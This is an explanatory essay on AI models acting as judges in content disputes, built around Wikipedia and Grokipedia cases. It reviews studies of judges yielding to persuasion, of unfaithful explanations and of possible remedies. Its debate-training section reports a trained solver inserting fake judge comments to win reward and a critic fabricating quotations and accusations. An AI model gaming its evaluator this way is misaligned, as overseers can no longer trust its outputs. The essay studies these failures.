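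Some challengers followed a script. They expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, cited expert authority or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. Another challenger was a language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

Asking the judge again, or making changes that should not matter, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. The researchers report that scripted pressure changed 25% to 71% of verdicts. That range matches the results for one script, the false claim about reviewers, on tasks with a yes-or-no verdict. Milder scripts often changed far fewer verdicts. The adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%, depending on the task. The turn-by-turn figures show less change, with about half of the original verdicts still standing after ten turns.

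Repeating the mild doubt, the counterargument or the appeal to authority had almost no further effect after the second turn. People on Wikipedia give in to repetition partly because they get tired, and a model doesn't. If Colin pasted from the memoir thirty times, he would probably persuade an AI judge little more than if he did it twice. He would do much better to ask a language model to write a new reply to each of the judge's answers.

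Under scripted pressure, between 56% and 63% of the judge's changes moved it away from the correct label. Against the adaptive persuader, 70% did. The researchers conclude that judges' tendency to give in overpowers accurate reassessment, but these shares need not mean that false arguments were more persuasive than true ones. The challenger always opposed the first verdict, so it argued for the wrong answer whenever the judge had been right. If a judge is right 65% of the time at first and gives way equally often whether it was right or wrong, 65% of its changes will be for the worse. Even if this explains the results, the pressure carried no useful information, and an appeal that works this way makes verdicts less accurate.

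The researchers chose borderline items, which inflates some of the figures. On an ordinary sample from one task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as successful. The researchers did not run the same test on people, so nobody knows whether an administrator would resist for longer.

Yes-or-no verdicts changed more often towards the restrictive answer, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while ratings from 1 to 5 changed more often towards the permissive one. If this carries over to rulings on disruption, pressure would tend to produce wrongful exclusions from a yes-or-no judge and wrongful admissions from a judge that gives ratings.

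Suttle and Lillis found that the same argument could have a very different effect as a reply to a model's verdict than in a fresh submission. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher thinking setting, reached a different verdict in 11% of trials when given the facts and an argument for the side it had originally rejected, and in 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier verdict. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to change its verdict when it could see the earlier one. An operator therefore can't assume that an appeal will have the same effect on every model.

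### Majorities, real and invented

In *Jagged Judges*, the false claim about three reviewers was the most effective tactic in the first turn, when it changed about 27% of verdicts, compared with roughly 20% for the others. Repeating it also worked better than mixing it with weaker tactics. The challenger in the experiment only had to assert that other reviewers disagreed, whereas someone who wants to fake a consensus on Wikipedia has to recruit friends or run several accounts, which can leave evidence.

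Real majorities also sway AI judges. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them the true general belief and the others the false one, and let them discuss each debate for three rounds. Judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

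Outnumbered judges switched answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Across these uniform panels of three, those with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. In one of the three-judge conditions, the correct minority switched more often despite being more confident, but that difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for confidence (p = .22).

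The pattern reversed when the panel mixed models from different companies. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the majority's view, while 27.8% of mistaken ones were corrected. The researchers had also given the mixed judges different personal backgrounds to adopt, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. The result fits the theoretical case for diverse juries.

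Requiring judges to agree reduced accuracy the most. Uniform panels in which most judges held the true belief were right 92.6% of the time before discussion and 81.9% after they had to agree. The Arbitration Committee's near-unanimous votes, which members agreed on in private, could also hide cases where members gave up correct views to reach agreement.

People did better without discussion. When the researchers combined individual answers into votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With ordinary majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Talking after reading the debate did not improve groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The researchers calculated the votes from answers that people had given in other versions of the experiment, so the results show what voting could have achieved, not how people behave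 when they know that their vote counts.

Weighting votes by confidence would be risky on a talk page, because an editor who knew that confident votes counted for more would claim to be certain. People in the experiment had no stake in the answer and no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

### Reasons that don't match causes

An operator might hope to tell from a judge's explanations whether it yielded to polish or pressure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether such explanations can be trusted. In most of the experiments, five small open models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped or replaced the labels without changing the texts.

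The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers' measure of the change ran from about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical explanations and 1 means as different as possible. These figures are suspiciously high, because 0.5 on this scale already means that two texts have nothing in common, and two explanations of the same comparison should have plenty in common. The researchers may instead have reported another measure they define, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In either case, a reader could not have learned from the explanation alone what led to the verdict.

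The labels could also change the verdict. After judges had ruled with false labels, the researchers revealed the true ones, and the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when judges first had to write notes quoting the evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Part of that drop may have occurred because judges with no preference have less to revise. When judges used the notes and saw no labels, they called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie.

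Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error, and their models are small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a stronger judge. Anyone can check that the diffs cited in an arbitration finding are real, but not that they were the reason for the vote. The identity test is a better check on an AI judge because it doesn't depend on the judge's explanation.

### Training debaters against a model judge

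In the experiments described so far, researchers told the debaters what to do. Training instead lets a debater learn what the judge rewards. In an early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, trained a Llama model by having it debate copies of itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author said that debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

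*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers. In the comparison condition, a solver called Alice earned a reward when the judge accepted her answer. In debate, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised her solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times, Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob got the rest. The researchers had an answer key but did not use it for training in either condition.

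Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

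(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. It matters more that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak, because an operator without an answer key can't tell when a model has started to deceive its judge, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The improvement depended on keeping Bob brief. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited him to between 50 and 150 words. Like Wikipedia's word limit on complaints about behaviour, this stops someone from overwhelming the judge with text, but it can leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

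The researchers had told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but later he rarely conceded anything, even with the limit. Some of his objections identified real gaps, and others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The Wikipedia equivalent of such a quibble is demanding a citation for text that already has one. The quibbles seldom won Bob a majority of the judge's votes.

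When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob turned to fabricated quotations and false accusations. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped the weakened judge considerably, but Alice also learned to write in capital letters and accuse Bob. A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge.

The researchers also trained Bob with the answer key while Alice stayed fixed. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or too erratic for him to learn from. A newcomer with a sound objection would fare as badly with a stubborn judge as with a gullible one.

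The paper also describes results from another team, which trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. All of these problems have answers that a program can check. Nobody has shown that debate training would keep a judge accurate on a question like how much weight the memoir deserves.

### Picking a winner and excluding a contribution

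In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues asked the judge to decide which debater had given the most true, useful information, so one side had to win. When a judge rules on whether editors were disruptive, both may deserve exclusion, or neither.

A judge can therefore be good at picking the better-behaved editor and bad at deciding whom to exclude. Suppose a judge scores how disruptive each editor is from 0 to 10 and excludes anyone who scores more than 5. It gives Marta 3 and Colin 6, so it excludes only Colin. A harsher judge gives each editor three points more, so it excludes both Marta, with 6, and Colin, with 9. Both judges rate Marta as less disruptive, so they would get the same mark on a test that only involved picking the better editor.

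The mix of cases is different too. In most debate experiments, exactly one of the two answers is right. On a talk page, most contributions are legitimate, so even a judge that rarely errs can be wrong about most of the contributions it excludes.

*Jagged Judges* comes closest to testing exclusion, because its judges ruled on one text at a time and could find that nothing was wrong. But they decided only whether a text was harmful, evasive or written by AI, and never whether a series of acceptable comments had stopped a discussion from reaching a conclusion.

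These experiments also leave out standing, which may affect how leniently the Arbitration Committee treats people. The debaters are "Alice" and "Bob" or "Side A" and "Side B", with no history of good work and no friends to vouch for them. The nearest substitute for standing is the official-looking but meaningless badges that Tapwal and colleagues attached to some summaries. In three of the five models, when the badges changed verdicts, nearly all of the change was towards the summary that the badge favoured. Their measure gives only the direction of the change, so the badges may have changed many verdicts or only a few.

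A badge on a summary is also much simpler than an editor's reputation. To learn whether an AI judge would favour an administrator over a newcomer, researchers would have to run the identity test on whole editing histories and include many cases where the right answer is to exclude nobody.

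## Automated adjudication in use: edit flagging and Grokipedia

Software has scored Wikipedia edits for years, but it usually leaves the decision to a person. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model to accept or reject changes that readers propose. Both systems judge real contributions to live articles, which none of the debate experiments did.

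### How a score becomes a flag

The Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES) scored each Wikipedia edit from 0 to 1 for the estimated probability that it was damaging. It added up the results of many decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no tests, and did not use a language model. Its developers trained it partly on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them. The developers also used edits by established editors, which they assumed were not damaging, so an editor's standing had some influence on the labels.

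A tool called RCFilters turned the scores into coloured dots on the list of recent changes. A yellow dot meant "maybe damaging", orange meant "likely damaging" and red meant "very likely damaging". The list also showed whether the editor had an account and a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

Suppose Tom, the newcomer who noticed that the bridge article misquotes the inquiry, corrects the quotation without logging in. ORES scores his edit 0.61, just above the 0.60 threshold for an orange dot. Someone reviewing recent changes sees the dot, opens the diff and decides whether to revert. Colin's weekly edits about the lorries would probably never get a dot, because each is tidy and ORES scored edits one at a time.

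### Edits just above and below a threshold

An edit that scores 0.61 is hardly worse than one that scores 0.59. If only the first is flagged and editors revert it much more often, the flag is probably the reason. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) applies this idea, known as a regression discontinuity design, to 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. It compares edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and counts how many of them other editors reverted within 48 hours.

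Flagging raised the estimated chance of a revert from about 25% to 47% at the orange threshold, from just under 6% to about 17% at the yellow one, and from 73% to 80% at the red one. The researchers trusted the red result less because bots on some editions automatically reverted edits above that threshold.

The researchers wanted to know whether flags would reduce "overprofiling", in which reviewers watch people who look suspicious and overlook equally bad edits by everyone else. They compared editors with and without accounts and, among those with accounts, editors with and without user pages.

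| Threshold | Editors | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the orange threshold, the gap between editors with and without accounts shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. Reviewers had been giving registered editors the benefit of the doubt, and the flags led them to check those editors' changes. At the red threshold, the flag affected unregistered editors slightly more, but far fewer edits scored that high.

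The gap between editors with and without user pages instead grew at the yellow threshold, from under 2 points to almost 11. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not have been overprofiling editors without user pages to begin with, which fits the small gap below the threshold. That doesn't explain why the flag then affected those editors so much more. Reviewers may have taken a flag more seriously when the editor also looked new.

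### Whether the flags made reverts fairer

Equal revert rates are not fair if the extra reverts are mistakes, so the researchers also counted controversial reverts, those that a third editor undid, as Piskorski and Gorbatâi had done. Among reverts of unregistered editors, the controversial share fell with the flag from 3.08% to 2.81% near the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% near the red threshold. They found no clear change for editors without user pages.

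TeBlunthuis and colleagues concluded from the narrower gap and the fall in controversial reverts that flags can make moderation fairer, though not for every group. They took the fall as a sign that fewer good edits were being reverted. However, the fall was in the share of reverts that were controversial, and the number of reverts had risen sharply. For every 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the orange threshold, their estimates imply about 10 controversial reverts without the flag (335 × 3.08%) and 14 with it (502 × 2.81%). With the flag, an unregistered editor was therefore somewhat more likely to face a revert that somebody else thought was wrong.

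The flag might also have discouraged people from restoring good edits. The third editor could see the same orange dot as the reviewer and may have been less willing to defend an edit that the software had labeled "likely damaging".

The gap narrowed because reviewers became stricter with registered editors, not because they became more lenient with unregistered ones. That may still be an improvement if the extra reverts removed real damage. But the researchers found that ORES overestimated how often unregistered editors' edits were damaging. If it did so near the thresholds, those edits were damaging less often than registered editors' edits with the same score, so reverting both groups at equal rates would still have been too harsh on unregistered editors.

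The study describes a system that Wikipedia has since changed. By 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation had replaced the ORES service with the Lift Wing platform, which ran the older damage models alongside newer "revert risk" models. The newer models predict whether editors will revert an edit, so they can reproduce the community's mistakes as well as its good decisions. On some editions, a tool called Automoderator uses them to automatically revert edits that score above a chosen threshold. The 2020 results may not hold for these models, and they are weak evidence about automatic reverts because the measured effect depended on how reviewers reacted to a coloured dot.

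### Grokipedia's reviewer

Grok, xAI's language model, writes Grokipedia's articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can't edit the text, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, and Grok decides whether to make it. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a centralised reviewer that also writes an explanation of its decision. A writer in *Prospect* found that Grok had invented a subtitle for their first book. They could suggest a correction and cite a source, but Grok had to check the claim and make the change.

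Many of the early suggestions were about contested subjects. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site in late October and November 2025. On Wikipedia, the pages with the largest share of editors were mostly about people in the news. On Grokipedia, they included the pages on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change.

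Grok also suggests changes to its own articles and then decides whether to accept them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed these decisions, and the Columbia Journalism Review published the results in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026). The analysis found that Grok had come to make more than three quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

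In one case, Grok proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition, partly because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". A Wikipedia editor might well have given the same reason. To find out whether Grok applies that reason evenly, someone would have to propose equally trivial additions about politicians of both parties.

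Another of Grok's suggestions was simply false. On 31 January, a day after the release of a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, it proposed adding to Musk's article that Musk had never appeared in them. The new batch mentioned him several times.

### The months without decisions

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Before late April, Grok approved 76.5% of the suggestions tagged as factual updates. The median decision in the Tow Center's data took about three minutes.

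The tag is weak evidence that a suggestion was factual. It covered 97% of the dataset, and the Tow Center had found spam, vandalism and attempts to introduce political bias among the suggestions. The 76.5% can't be compared directly with the Tow Center's 70%, because the two figures cover different periods and the 76.5% seems to include Grok's own suggestions.

Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human requests. The busiest submitted more than 8,000, across 4,000 pages, while over half of all contributors made only one. Frequent contributors may have learned which requests Grok tends to accept. If, for example, Grok accepted 90% of requests from the 13 and 70% of human requests overall, its acceptance rate for everyone else would be about 55%. The overall rate would then overstate an ordinary reader's chance of getting a change made.

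The decisions stopped in late April. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day people submitted them, and every later one was still "in review" in August. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public. Other people had been waiting since June for an answer to the same suggestion. By then 13,002 suggestions were unresolved, and the site had made no announcement about the halt.

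The log of past decisions had also changed. On 14 March, Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in bulk, which removed many of the passages people had highlighted. The log then showed accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive recorded ten approved suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes.

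Grokipedia has since resumed reviewing edits. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reported that the site began updating again in late September. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), reported that Grokipedia was accepting edits again by 1 October and had redesigned the page that lists them live. The acceptance rates all predate the restart, and Grok may now decide differently.

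### A flag compared with a ruling

The same score can have very different effects depending on whether it is used to flag an edit or to rule on it. Of every 100 edits just above Wikipedia's yellow threshold, people reverted about 17. Software that automatically reverted flagged edits would have reverted all 100. Some of the other 83 were probably damage that nobody noticed, but many must have been fine. Even at the red threshold, editors left about one in five flagged edits in place.

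For this reason, Wikipedia's fully automatic tools, such as ClueBot NG, deal mainly with the most obvious vandalism. Human review is not complete protection, though, since the jump at the orange threshold shows that reviewers treated nearly identical edits differently because of a dot. A tired reviewer who reverts every edit with a dot adds no independent check on the software.

If that reviewer wrongly reverts Tom's correction, Marta can restore it in a few seconds. On Grokipedia she can only ask Grok to reconsider, and an error that comes from how the model reads a source is likely to recur. Grok's mistakes are also harder to count. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could look for Wikipedia reverts that a third person undid, but only Grok can undo a decision on Grokipedia.

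### Acceptance rates and fairness

Grok accepted a slightly smaller share of its own suggestions than of people's, but it could still be biased towards its own if they were worse. These invented results show how that could happen if Grok and people each made 1,000 suggestions.

| | Grok's suggestions | People's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 600 | 850 |
| Good suggestions rejected | 30 (5%) | 170 (20%) |
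| Bad suggestions | 400 | 150 |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 97 (24%) | 20 (13%) |
| All suggestions accepted | 667 (67%) | 700 (70%) |

This Grok is four times as likely to reject a good suggestion from a person as a good one of its own, and nearly twice as likely to accept a bad suggestion of its own as a bad one from a person. The totals in the bottom row match the Tow Center's findings, but a fair reviewer could have produced the same totals, as with the Arbitration Committee's bans.

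We can't tell from Grok's approval which suggestions were good, so somebody other than Grok has to check them. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up. Another article confused him with a baseball player and coach of the same name.

Slanted articles don't settle whether Grok rules on suggestions fairly, either. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using 1,162 politicians in February and 1,614 in November. Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were on average further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats had roughly the same slant as Wikipedia's. Grok may have accepted slanted suggestions, or it may have written slanted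 articles but ruled on suggestions fairly.

### How to audit Grok's decisions

Grok's decisions should be easier to audit than the Arbitration Committee's, because most suggestions concern one passage. An auditor would first save each suggestion as it arrived, with the article's text and any cited sources, so that later changes to the log couldn't alter the evidence.

The auditor would sample both accepted and rejected suggestions from Grok, from occasional contributors and from frequent ones. No single person should supply more than a few suggestions, or the 13 busiest contributors would dominate the results. If the auditor picked extra rejections because they are rarer, the calculations would have to correct for the oversampling.

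At least three people would then rate each suggestion without knowing who made it or what Grok decided. Rating suggestions only as "good" or "harmful" would not be enough. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) sorted the reasons for rejecting 690 edits on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into 17 types. Low-value changes to formatting or wording accounted for 363 of the rejected edits, or 53%. Many did no harm but weren't worth making. Raters of Grokipedia's suggestions would need a category for such changes, and an option for changes they can't judge.

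The raters would need to agree on what counts as a good source. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites many more sources that English Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted or consider generally unreliable. Rejecting a suggestion that relies on such a source might be correct under Wikipedia's rules but inconsistent with Grok's own practice. The raters could judge the suggestion by each standard separately, so that a disagreement about sources isn't mistaken for favouritism.

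With these ratings, the auditor could run the equal-error test, comparing how often Grok rejected good suggestions from each group. Reliably detecting a difference between wrongful rejection rates of 10% and 15% would take nearly 700 good suggestions from each group. If three people each spent ten minutes on every suggestion, comparing two groups would take about 700 hours, plus the time spent on suggestions that turned out to be bad.

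Testing Grok for political fairness would require matched edit suggestions. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* gives the example of a sentence about Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signing an abortion law. Grokipedia's version opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia's just reports the signing. A tester could ask Grok to delete that phrase and an equivalent one from a Democrat's biography, submitting each request several times to allow for random variation. Other pairs would have to contain false or slanted claims, so that the tester could see whether Grok lets them through. Those claims shouldn't go into a public encyclopedia, so xAI would have to provide a private copy of the system.

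The auditor should also check the article itself after each decision, since the log may list a change as rejected when it is in the text. The audit also needs a rule for suggestions that get no decision, such as counting them as excluded after 30 days. For five months Grok answered no suggestions from any group of contributors. Because this treated all groups equally, an audit that looked only at its decisions would have found nothing wrong. The 30-day rule would have exposed the problem by the end of May.

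## Procedures that may make judging fairer

An operator who finds unfair rulings in an audit still has to change the procedure that produced them. Some possible remedies come from Wikipedia's practice, and AI researchers have tested others, mostly on tasks simpler than deciding which contributions should count.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names | Favouring well-known people | Tested on AI debaters, not on separate judges |
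| Separate conduct from content | Punishing people for unpopular claims | Wikipedia's practice only |
| Limit length and turns | Swamping or wearing down the judge | Word limit tested in debate training; otherwise Wikipedia's practice |
| Answer doubtful arguments instead of striking them | Losing a sound argument | Rebuttals tested, with mixed results; down-weighting only inferred |
| Abstain and pass cases to people | Errors on hard cases | Tested on AI judges of facts and preferences |
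| Bound known biases | Reacting to irrelevant features | Tested on AI judges that score answers |
| Resolve disagreements jointly | Rewarding persuasion | Tested with AI judges |
| Use a model as mediator | Escalation | Tested with live groups on divisive topics, and on recorded disputes |
| Publish reasons, allow appeals, protect logs | Mistakes nobody can find or undo | Mostly Wikipedia's practice |

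### Hiding names

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how hiding identities affects AI debaters. Five copies of a model answered a question, and each then saw one other copy's answer before answering again. Copies of one model are equally reliable, so when two disagree, each should keep its own answer about as often as it adopts the other's.

The model Qwen-32B was far more deferential than that. On medical questions, it adopted the other copy's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was its own, the figures became 51% and 49%. The model also abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, but it corrected wrong answers 14.9% less often. Across five models and four tasks, the labels made models more deferential in 18 of 20 cases.

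These models were revising their own answers, and the labels only distinguished "self" from "peer", so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate judge would stop favouring a respected administrator if the administrator's name were removed.

Hiding editors' names from an AI judge makes it harder to spot sockpuppets and repeated misconduct. An operator could address this problem by using two judges. The first assesses only the arguments, without seeing names or histories. The second rules on conduct. It sees each person's edits in order under a code such as "Editor 4", but not the first judge's verdict. Someone with access to technical records checks whether Editor 4 and Editor 7 are the same person, and tells the second judge only the answer.

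The codes would not fully hide an editor's experience, because a long edit history would still reveal it. The operator could show the second judge only the past six months of edits on the disputed topic, but that limit would hide a slow campaign that began a year ago and prevent the judge from crediting good work on other topics.

### Separating conduct from content

A judge that thinks Colin is wrong about the lorries may be too quick to call him disruptive. Wikipedia addresses this by having different people decide whether someone is wrong and whether they are disruptive. An operator could likewise use separate judges with separate prompts.

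Misuse of sources falls between the two, but part of it is easy to check. A separate checker could look up each source and report whether it supports the editor's claim, contradicts it, or can't be found. The conduct judge would then know how many of Colin's citations were false without having to decide why the bridge fell. This would not catch an editor who quotes accurately but removes the best sources.

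Accusations need checking too. *Evidence phase*, a guide by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, warns parties that "argument is not evidence" and asks them to support each part of a serious allegation with diffs, which show specific edits. An arbitrator or clerk may remove statements without adequate support. An AI conduct judge could similarly ignore any accusation that doesn't link to a specific edit.

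The drawback of separation is that the conduct judge can't consider how a ban will affect the article, as in the case about the history of Jews in Poland.

The support for this remedy comes from a Wikipedia rule, not from an experiment. It would be simple to test on an AI judge. A tester could attach the same record of behaviour to a true claim and a false one, then compare how often the judge excludes the person making each claim when given one prompt or two.

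### Limiting length and turns

In Wikipedia arbitration, each named party normally gets about 1,000 words and 100 diffs, and everyone else gets about 500 words and 50 diffs. AI judges may need similar limits because they can favour whoever writes more, as happened in Google DeepMind's debate training.

A word limit for each person puts someone accused by a group at a disadvantage. Ten opponents with 500 words each can write 5,000 words of accusations, while the accused has 1,000 words to reply. Accusing someone also takes fewer words than explaining an edit. An operator could instead give each side the same total, but then somebody has to decide who is on which side. It could also allow a fixed number of words for each allegation and the same number for the reply.

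Limiting turns matters most after the verdict. In *Jagged Judges*, a persuader that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed most verdicts within ten turns. If Colin could reply only once, and only with something new, he would have much less chance to change the verdict this way.

### Answering a doubtful argument

A judge that suspects an argument is worthless can leave it in the discussion, note its doubt and ask the other side to respond. It can then give the argument little weight if the response is convincing.

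Hearing a response before striking a doubted rebuttal could prevent much of the damage from wrongful strikes. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly struck 10% of sound rebuttals kept all seven only 48% of the time. Suppose the judge instead keeps the rebuttals it doubts until it hears a response, then accepts 80% of the sound ones among them. Each sound rebuttal is then kept with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and all seven are kept 87% of the time.

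The 80% figure is invented. Experiments give mixed support for using rebuttals. In debate training, a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but made no difference to the standard one. An argument that stays in the transcript can keep misleading the judge after it has been rebutted, especially if it contains a fabricated quotation.

Down-weighting an argument is harder to audit than striking it. An auditor can count the arguments a judge struck from each side, but can't easily tell if the judge gave one side's arguments half as much weight.

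Repetition is easier to handle. Software can merge Colin's thirty copies of the memoir passage into one and note how many there were, which saves readers time without removing his argument.

### Passing hard cases to people

An AI judge could rule only when it is confident and leave the other cases to people. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult because language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them.

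*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to set the confidence cut-off with a statistical guarantee. The operator compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of cases that people have already decided. Starting with only the most confident verdicts, the operator gradually lowers the cut-off and stops before the upper estimate of the disagreement rate, which allows for sampling error, exceeds a chosen limit. If new cases resemble the sample, the disagreement rate for verdicts above the cut-off will stay within that limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

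The researchers estimated confidence by prompting a model several times with different sets of human-labelled examples and measuring how far its answers agreed. If a cheap model wasn't confident enough, they passed the case to a stronger one. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the combined system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Each trial used 500 cases to set the confidence cut-offs.

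Sometimes a judge is unsure only because it lacks information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small open models decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. An unsure judge searched the web and tried again, and abstained if still unsure. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of cases that one judge could decide from 7% to 82% on a set of real search queries. With a limit of 10%, it could decide only 2%, even with searching.

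The paper's main results come from trying many pairs of cut-offs and keeping the best, but its proof assumes the pair was chosen in advance. The paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this. A judge that searched the web during a Wikipedia dispute would have to ignore pages that had copied the disputed article.

These guarantees limit the error rate across all of a judge's verdicts, but for exclusion the relevant quantity is the share of exclusions that are wrong. The hypothetical judge from the section on fairness made about 52 mistakes in 1,000 contributions, so it would easily meet a 10% limit on errors, even though more than half of its exclusions were wrong.

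An operator should therefore set the limit on exclusions alone. If independent raters check 29 randomly chosen exclusions and find no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of exclusions are wrong. If they find one mistake, they need a sample of 46 to support the same conclusion. The raters would have to judge the contributions without knowing the verdicts.

The guarantee also weakens when people adapt to the judge. Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the guarantee held. But those answers weren't written to fool the judge. An editor who learned which phrases made the judge confident would produce cases unlike the ones used to set the cut-off.

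Finally, somebody has to decide the cases where the judge abstains. Badshah and colleagues did not include human review in their experiment. If a judge abstains on 37% of 1,000 contributions and a person needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them would take about 62 hours. These cases are also harder for people. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 82% of human raters agreed with the majority on cases where the judge abstained, compared with 90% on the others. A third of Wikipedia's requests for comment already go stale, partly because too few volunteers are willing to close difficult ones.

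### Putting a bound on known biases

Abstention doesn't help if a judge is confidently biased. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, tried to limit how much a bias can change a judge's scores. Their guarantee is

Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

D is a batch of answers, and D′ is the same batch after a random change that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting one answer. M gives the adjusted scores, and the double bars measure the overall distance between the two sets of scores. The probability that the scores move by more than τ is guaranteed to be at most δ.

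To achieve this, the researchers first measure how much such changes typically move the scores. They then pull all the scores towards a central value, which shrinks the differences between them, and add random noise. When δ is 1%, the typical movement must be less than about a fourteenth of τ.

The noise contributes less than the paper suggests. In the privacy methods that inspired this one, more noise gives more protection. Here the theorem only caps the noise, and the guarantee would hold with almost none. Most of the protection comes from moving the scores closer together, which also shrinks the real differences between good and bad answers.

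A procedure can reduce the effect of formatting on a judge's scores without changing its decisions, which is a serious weakness if the judge excludes everything above a cut-off. Suppose a comment scores 6 for disruption when its citations are badly formatted and 4 when they are tidy, and the cut-off is 5. Moving both scores nine tenths of the way towards 5 turns them into 5.1 and 4.9. The effect of formatting falls from 2 points to 0.2, but the judge still excludes the untidy version and admits the tidy one.

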